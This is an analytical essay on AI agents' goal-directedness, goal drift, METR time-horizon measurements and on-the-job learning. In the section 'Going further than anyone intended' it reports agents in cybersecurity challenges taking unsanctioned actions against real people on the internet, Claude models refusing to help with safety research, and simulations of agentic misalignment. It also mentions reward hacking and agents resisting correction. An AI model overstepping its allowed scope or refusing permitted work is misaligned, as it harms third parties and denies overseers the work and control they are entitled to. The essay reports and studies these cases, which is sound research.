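AutoGPT, the best known of the early agent programs, ran GPT-4 in a loop and had it set its own subtasks towards a user's goal. It usually repeated itself without making progress. Ruthenis infers from this that GPT-4 had no agency for the loop to bring out.

Today's coding agents use a loop hardly more complicated than the ones used in 2023, yet newer models in such loops finish software tasks that take a skilled person hours. If a simple loop is a fair test of agency, newer models have passed it. If the test was unfair because the 2023 models made too many mistakes at each step, their failure is little evidence about later models.

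The claim about staying on target is harder to answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Ruthenis that agency over long tasks had probably been rising for years. He expected it to keep rising as developers trained models in more varied environments, because the skills should transfer to new ones. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only enough to keep a model on target for tasks up to a certain length. Ruthenis also expected each increase in that length to require much more computing power, and thought the models would never learn a method that works for tasks of any length.

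They disagree about whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for longer than its training prepared it to. Whether it has a goal at all, and where that goal came from, are separate questions. An agent that looks for the billing bug because a developer asked is pursuing a goal it was given. If it continues after a second test fails, it is also persisting. If it decides, unasked, that the shop needs a new refund policy and starts writing one, it has originated a goal.

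### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability or may not be using it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. If acting at random produces a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, the model scores 0.5 for building a 16 cm tower. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

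R* is hard to find. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could learn their heights only from measurements with a typical error of 10%, but it could measure as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

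A study in spring 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap.

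The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But it covers only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing that goal instead. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores describe an older kind of model.

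### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model that fails has lost its goal or misunderstood its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

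They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many failures may have come from a mistaken map rather than the lack of a goal. But some of these matches are bound to be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did.

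The strongest evidence for goals inside a model comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026). They asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write programs with two to four listed subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, an intention forms before the action, allows different ways of carrying it out, and lasts until the action is complete. The researchers looked for these three properties in the model.

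They found 122 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose combined output represents the next subtask. From this output they could get a correct English description of the subtask over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began writing the relevant code. When they copied the output from a program in one language into a program in another, the model carried out the same subtask about 87% of the time on average, using different code.

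The representation also lasts while the model writes the code. This is surprising because a transformer can't carry an internal state forward for long. Passing the state from one token to the next uses up a layer each time, and the layers soon run out. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in its prompt, compares it with the code so far and works out what is left. To test this, they made a wider set of 250 heads read a different task description. The model switched to the subtask in that description about 94% of the time.

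This is good evidence that a language model can have a goal in a functional sense, and also evidence that the goal depends on the prompt. The user had listed every subtask, and the model followed whichever list its attention heads attended to. Another participant in the discussion between Kokotajlo and Ruthenis distinguished between tasks that a new worker with good notes could take over at any moment and tasks that depend on weeks of familiarity. A model that works out its goal afresh at every step is like a series of new workers, and its performance will depend on the notes.

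### Holding on to a goal

If a model infers its goal from context, its own earlier actions in that context may distort the goal. Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective, are consistent with this. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents drifted to some degree on long tasks that pushed them towards a competing goal, partly because they copied patterns in their own history more as that history grew.

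In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model was told to maximise profit while managing a simulated share portfolio for 30 steps, during which messages and news pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from this goal, but the newer models kept to it almost perfectly.

Then Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others seemed to recognise the goal but did not pursue it effectively.

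A model can also keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually did, so reasoning seems to help a model detect what its new instructions require.

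*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question that divides Ruthenis and Kokotajlo more directly, because it made tasks longer without making them much harder. An agent had to collect a set number of matching items from a code repository, and a hidden checker counted only valid items that the agent had not already submitted. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks with 50 items. With 100 items, they completed only three of nine tasks in each condition.

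That looks like Ruthenis's fixed distance, but in a related experiment the agents had mostly lost track of their progress, which a written list can fix. A simple program that recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 31% to 69% in one setup and from 17% to 78% in another. Stopping the agent from declaring itself finished too early was not enough on its own.

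A list works well when progress can be measured by counting items. On a messier job, an agent has to judge at each step which information to keep. Ruthenis counts this judgement among the abilities models lack, and these results can't rule out that possibility.

### Going further than anyone intended

In some 2026 evaluations, agents were too persistent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The name fits agents that pursue an assigned goal in a way that nobody wanted.

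Confusion about what was real may explain some incidents of this kind. Anthropic identified four in its own evaluations, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The agents' conduct in UK AISI's test is alarming, but the assigned challenge is enough to explain it. An agent with goals of its own could have used the internet for something unrelated to the challenge. Anthropic reached a similar judgement about reckless behaviour in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the company is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals. Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, and a hidden goal would be hard to detect if it led to the same actions.

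Some evidence also suggests that models can have motives no user assigned. In simulations of models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model does harm because a user asked, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on its own motivations. The simulations were designed to find such failures, so they are a poor guide to how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

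Refusals are a milder example. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. A model that refuses is putting another priority ahead of the user's goal. That priority most likely came from training, not from the user or the model's own choice.

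### What models do with a free choice

Very few experiments let a model choose its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which took two or four ingredients in the right order. The game gave no extra reward for learning more recipes. It ended with a surprise test on all six.

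People tried a range of potions and often cycled through the recipes once they knew them. They brewed the chosen potion successfully 40% of the time and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step hardly changed which potions it chose.

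Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the task was meant to encourage. That seems a little harsh, since repeating a recipe is sensible if the job is to brew potions, and nobody had told the players to learn all six. The models lacked the curiosity that made people explore anyway. But Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and scored almost perfectly on the test, so not all language models have this limit.

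### Does general agentic intelligence need self-chosen goals?

General agentic intelligence requires a system to choose its own sub-goals, but someone else can choose the final goal. Sutton's account of intelligence also allows this. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". A chess program's reward might be for winning and a squirrel's for getting nuts, and neither chose it. Sutton would add a drive to understand the environment, but a designer could supply that too.

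Some researchers build "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and receive an internal reward for approaching them. The argument for such agents is that an agent in an unfamiliar field has no teacher to tell it what to learn next, so it needs a way to judge what is worth trying. An agent does need this, but it can make those judgments while serving a goal that someone else gave it. If a user asks it to master a new game, for example, experimenting with the controls is a sub-goal of that task.

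How much a system has to choose therefore depends on how broad its instructions are. "Fix this bug" leaves it little to decide, while "find a worthwhile problem in number theory and solve it" leaves it almost everything. A system that did well with instructions as broad as the second would have all the goal-setting ability that general agentic intelligence requires, even if it never acted without being asked. There is little evidence on whether current models can do this, because nearly every benchmark supplies a goal, and people posed the open problems that AI solved in 2026. The potion game is a small test of this ability, and most of the models did badly on it.

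Developers also have reasons not to want more than this. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on goals having limits. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that never drifts from its goal may resist people's attempts to correct it.

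## How much work can models do without help?

The amount of work an agent can finish alone has grown enormously on the tasks that are easiest to measure. It is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR introduced this measure in 2025, mainly for software tasks, and its chart of the results is now some of the best-known evidence in the debate about AI progress. Critics doubt that the results apply beyond tidy programming problems.

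### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

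The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them. After people have checked for attempts that scored well by cheating, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On a logarithmic time scale, such a curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds at 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 71 minutes.

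A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's contractors, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. The developer who wrote the shop's billing code might fix the discount bug in ten minutes, but if a contractor needed two hours, METR would call it a two-hour task.

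Repetition doesn't make a task longer either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This is sensible, but it means the horizon is weak evidence of whether an agent can keep track of a long, repetitive job, such as the item-collecting tasks in which agents often lost count.

### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *WeirdML Time Horizons* makes a similar calculation from a different set of machine-learning problems. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

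| Model | METR, 50% horizon | WeirdML, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes (4 to 51 minutes) |
| o1 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 14.5 hours (8.6 to 24.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours | 30.6 hours (18.3 to 54.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) |

Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

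The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to show where its abilities end. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR had already increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but even longer tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

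The rate of growth is much more certain than any single horizon. METR's figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of a little under five months. WeirdML's doubling time is 4.8 months, even though its horizons are three to six times as long as METR's. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

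If current methods were approaching a ceiling on these tasks, doublings should be taking longer, and METR has seen no sign of that. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR points out that small differences in the early data can greatly change the estimated plateau, so no one can tell from the trend so far where it will end.

### Do small errors add up to failure?

LeCun has a well-known argument that long tasks must defeat language models. A model produces its output one step at a time, and each step has some small chance, e, of taking it off every path to a correct answer. If it can never get back, its chance of still being right after n steps is

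(1 − e)^n

Even with an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a model gets through 5,000 steps without an error less than 1% of the time. Improving the model lowers the error rate, but at any rate above zero, success is very unlikely if the task is long enough. LeCun was writing about tokens, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's actions.

METR's data make it possible to test this. If a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its success rate on a task of t hours is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This equals 80% when t is 0.32 times h. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes.

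Other models also fall short of the prediction. The figures for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon as measured |
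|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 5.2 hours | about 4 hours |

(METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes with its original tasks and at about 3 hours with the enlarged set.)

Models are less reliable on short tasks than the formula implies, but much better at long tasks than their record on short ones suggests. Opus 4.6 managed 80% at 70 minutes. With a constant failure rate, it would have dropped to 50% at 3.6 hours, but it didn't drop to that level until 12 hours.

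The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If it failed at random at a constant rate, six attempts at such a task would all have the same result only 3% to 7% of the time.

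Mixing easy and hard kinds of task also produces the shape of METR's curve. Suppose a model has a horizon of 200 hours on half of the tasks and 90 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Its overall success rate would be 79% on 70-minute tasks and 48% on 12-hour tasks, almost exactly what METR found for Opus 4.6. A 12-hour horizon would then be a poor description of the model on either kind of task.

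So LeCun's formula seems to miss the main reason agents fail at these tasks. Many failures happen because the task requires something the model can't do, not because small errors accumulate. Longer tasks are more likely to require a skill the model lacks, so length still matters. But a missing skill causes failure only on tasks that need it, and more training may teach the model that skill.

### What changes when an agent can recover

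The formula also assumes that errors can't be corrected. The agent that fixed the billing bug made an incomplete edit, saw a test fail and made a second edit. Under LeCun's formula, the first edit would have ruled out a correct answer.

An agent's chance of finishing a long task depends on the rate of errors it doesn't repair. If it makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs none of these errors, it has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If it repairs 99% of them, its chance is about 90%. The remaining errors still compound, as LeCun says, but at a hundredth of the rate.

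This may be part of why horizons have grown so fast. Raising the share of errors an agent repairs from 99% to 99.5% halves the number that survive, and therefore doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate.

However, an agent can repair only the errors it notices. In software, a crash or a failed test reveals many of them. But if an agent misjudges what a client wants on the first day of a project, there may be no error message, and all its later work builds on the mistake. The compounding argument is therefore strongest where nothing checks the intermediate steps.

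### Is the measure any good?

Gary Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is too low to mean much. When METR's result for Mythos Preview caused alarm, he replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has always been the central problem with generative AI, and that nobody had data for 95% or 99% success.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes if the failure rate is constant, but about 20 seconds with the flatter curve that fits Opus 4.6. Neither figure is believable as a measurement, but Marcus is right that a model can have a horizon of many hours and still fail quite often at small tasks.

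Frequent failures matter less when someone can easily check the work. OpenAI's researchers evidently find their coding agents very useful even though the agents are unreliable. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification rather than to scaling the model. His argument counts against relying on pretraining alone, but not against combining a language model with those tools.

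Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR's tasks and its human completion times. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences in these tasks, which involve no other people or agents and take place in surroundings that mostly stay the same until the agent acts. METR acknowledged this in its original paper and scored its tasks for "messiness". No model in that paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are the most like real work. That headline would have been a useful corrective, though the paper tested models available by early 2025.

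Witkin also points out that about a third of the tasks in METR's main source had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. The human times came from only about three successful attempts per task, largely by people in the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for finishing fast. If people took too long, METR overestimated the length of the tasks and therefore the ability of the models.

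These are good reasons to distrust the exact horizons, but they are a weaker explanation for the trend. If all the human times were twice too long, every horizon would double, but horizons would still grow at the same rate. A bias that differed between short and long tasks could change that rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. But this would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the real growth would be faster.

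### Tasks without an answer key

The most serious objection is that METR measured performance on tasks that a program could score. Training with automatic rewards favours the same kind of task, so time horizons could keep doubling while models made little progress on other kinds of work.

On 20 November 2026, METR responded with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that call for judgment. Capabilities on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much less well on the judgment tasks.

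In one of them, models had to design a new way of evaluating AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Models have still improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than producing something METR would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which is understandable when the only measurements are experts' opinions of a few designs.

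Research judgment has been just as hard for models in a simpler test format. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people, so even human researchers often disagree about what is worth doing.

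Three months later, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. These results make it unlikely that the large gains of 2026 in mathematics and programming brought a comparable gain in this kind of judgment. They aren't evidence that models are getting worse, because with only 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by ten percentage points in either direction.

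METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that models don't always do well when a result can be checked. In this public contest, volunteers look for ways to train a small language model faster, and they can check whether an idea works by timing the training run. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contributors METR interviewed spent most of their effort on ideas that didn't work, and METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labor.

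METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve equal improvements. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

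The contest has a perfect way to check results but no known way to improve them, and the agents quickly ran out of good ideas. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. A reliable check greatly helps an agent that can already produce promising attempts, but the agent still has to come up with them. Here too, the newer models had some success where the older ones had none.

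### What happens to real requests

Benchmarks leave out most of what makes a job awkward, such as vague instructions and tools that don't work. OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these estimates for 2026:

| Human time the task would take | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
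| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The actual improvement was probably larger, because people give an agent harder work after they see it succeed.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Ease of checking probably isn't the only cause of these differences, since agents did better at communication even though code can be run and tested and no program can tell whether a message to colleagues was any good. Standards may also differ between the categories,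 since a passable message can count as a success while code that is nearly right usually can't.

OpenAI found that agents were still weak at research judgment and at planning experiments. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct, as one would expect when agents can't detect their own errors.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the METR chart is badly misleading. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend to the same models gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time METR's contractors would take. If that applied in full, it would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, but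 Naam is right that a gap would remain.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. OpenAI's own success rates only partly support this. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, about as fast as on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

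The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than any in the table. But the pattern makes sense. Agents now complete much longer tasks than before, while a persistent share of requests still fails regardless of length. If a fifth of requests were impossible as stated, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam tried to correct for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and reached the same overall conclusion, so bad requests are probably not the whole explanation.

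Less is known about Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Freelance projects

AI companies are unusual employers, and their staff know better than most people how to use an agent. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

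The best agent managed this for 2.5% of projects when the index came out. In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months and nearly doubled between two generations of Claude.

This is the best evidence so far against Ruthenis's prediction that skills learned through reinforcement learning would not carry over much to fields where checking is hard. It isn't decisive, because developers may have trained their models on similar projects, with other models or people as judges. That would still be progress on hard-to-check work, but it would come from training on that work rather than from skills learned in mathematics and code.

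A freelance project also comes with a brief and materials from a client who has already decided what to make. An agent needs judgment to do the project well, but it doesn't have to decide whether the project is worth doing. TASTE and METR's evaluation-design task test something closer to that decision, and scores on them have risen little or not at all.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work is therefore closing where someone else has defined the job, even if only a person can judge the result, but not clearly where the agent has to decide what is worth doing. At high reliability, the gap appears to be widening. The 80% horizon on METR's tasks rose from 25 minutes with GPT-5 to about four hours with Mythos Preview in less than a year, while the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real requests barely changed between March and October.

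## Can language models learn from experience after training?

New employees usually improve over their first few months, as colleagues correct their mistakes and they get used to the oddities of the job. A language model agent that misjudges a company's requests in March will tend to misjudge the same kinds of request in June, unless someone has changed its instructions or its developer has released a new model. Many people who doubt that language models will reach general agentic intelligence think the main thing missing is the ability to learn on the job.

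### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

Some of the reasons for not updating a model's weights after release are practical. One set of weights can serve millions of users at once, which is much cheaper than storing and running a different version for each company. If everyone's conversations updated the shared weights, one customer's secrets might reach another, and malicious users could train the model to behave badly. The developer's safety tests would also have been run on a version that no longer existed.

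The technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when training on new data changes the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the online shop's billing code. Each update changes the weights to reduce the model's error on that code. Many of those weights also help the model translate French, and nothing in the update preserves that skill. Researchers first saw this problem in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and large language models still have it.

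Mixing old training data with the new prevents much of the forgetting, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. The brain seems to divide learning between two systems instead. According to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns with little overlap, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually.

### What stands in for learning

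Deployed models rely on four substitutes.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The whole session, word for word | Everything, once the session ends; details, if the window fills up | Memory and computing power for every token |
| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | Anything it left out or can't put into words | Little storage, but the model must reread them |
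| Retrieval, which searches stored documents and adds the matches to the prompt | Complete documents | Anything the search misses, including patterns spread over many documents | An index, and a search for each request |
| Periodic retraining | New facts and skills, in the weights | Most of what is peculiar to one customer | A training run, new tests and months of delay |

The context window is the most faithful of these, but long contexts take a lot of memory. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose design is public, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Newer designs store less per token, but the total still grows with the length of the session.

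An agent can easily keep notes, but some skills are hard to write down. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and leaves notes for the next student, who has never played either. No student ever practises, however good the notes get. The billing agent's note that discounts can be empty is a much easier case, because one sentence contains everything the next session needs.

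### Patel's argument from the laboratories' behaviour

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel noted that AI companies were paying for specially built training tasks to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People, by contrast, don't have to practice with every program they might one day need. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

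Patel recalled a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. In Patel's view, human workers are valuable because they can learn all such tasks from a few corrections.

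The argument makes a good case about what models lacked in 2025, but it leaves out ordinary commercial reasons for training in advance. A company that expected to have a model that learns like a human in three years would still want to sell one that can use Excel now. It is also wasteful for a million copies of a model to learn the same program separately. Patel granted this for common tools like browsers, but replied that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company.

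### Two replies

In June 2026 Patel set out the case against this position in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. One reply is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general problem solver. Such a model would have little left to learn on the job and could work out the rest within a session. Training it might be hugely inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

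Patel answers that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a codebase, but they can't all try the same Amazon checkout page without the site blocking them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can avoid the blocking by building copies of websites, but they can't rerun an election or the first five years of a rocket company.

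The other reply is that learning within the context window may be enough. If an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Patel estimates that people take in about 2,000 words of language an hour, which comes to about two million words over six months of working days. Llama 3 would need nearly 900 gigabytes to hold that. This would be expensive for each worker but not absurd, at least if text is all that matters.

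Patel has two objections. First, people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases, whereas a model's context only gets longer. Second, what a model learns in one session isn't available in any other. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and this work does almost nothing to improve them. The second objection is stronger, but it shows only that putting experience into the weights would be very valuable, not that a model needs it to do a job.

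A commenter on the December essay suggests a third possibility, in which the learner is a whole organisation of agents. Thousands of copies would identify the skills they lacked, build training tasks and update the shared model. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, they might learn a job sooner because so many copies would be collecting it. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because the copies couldn't each be sent to fight a separate one.

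### A learner driver and a fleet of cars

All these replies are attempts to get around poor sample efficiency, which means needing a lot of data to learn something. Driving is the usual example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, or 330,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on, or 17 million times as far.

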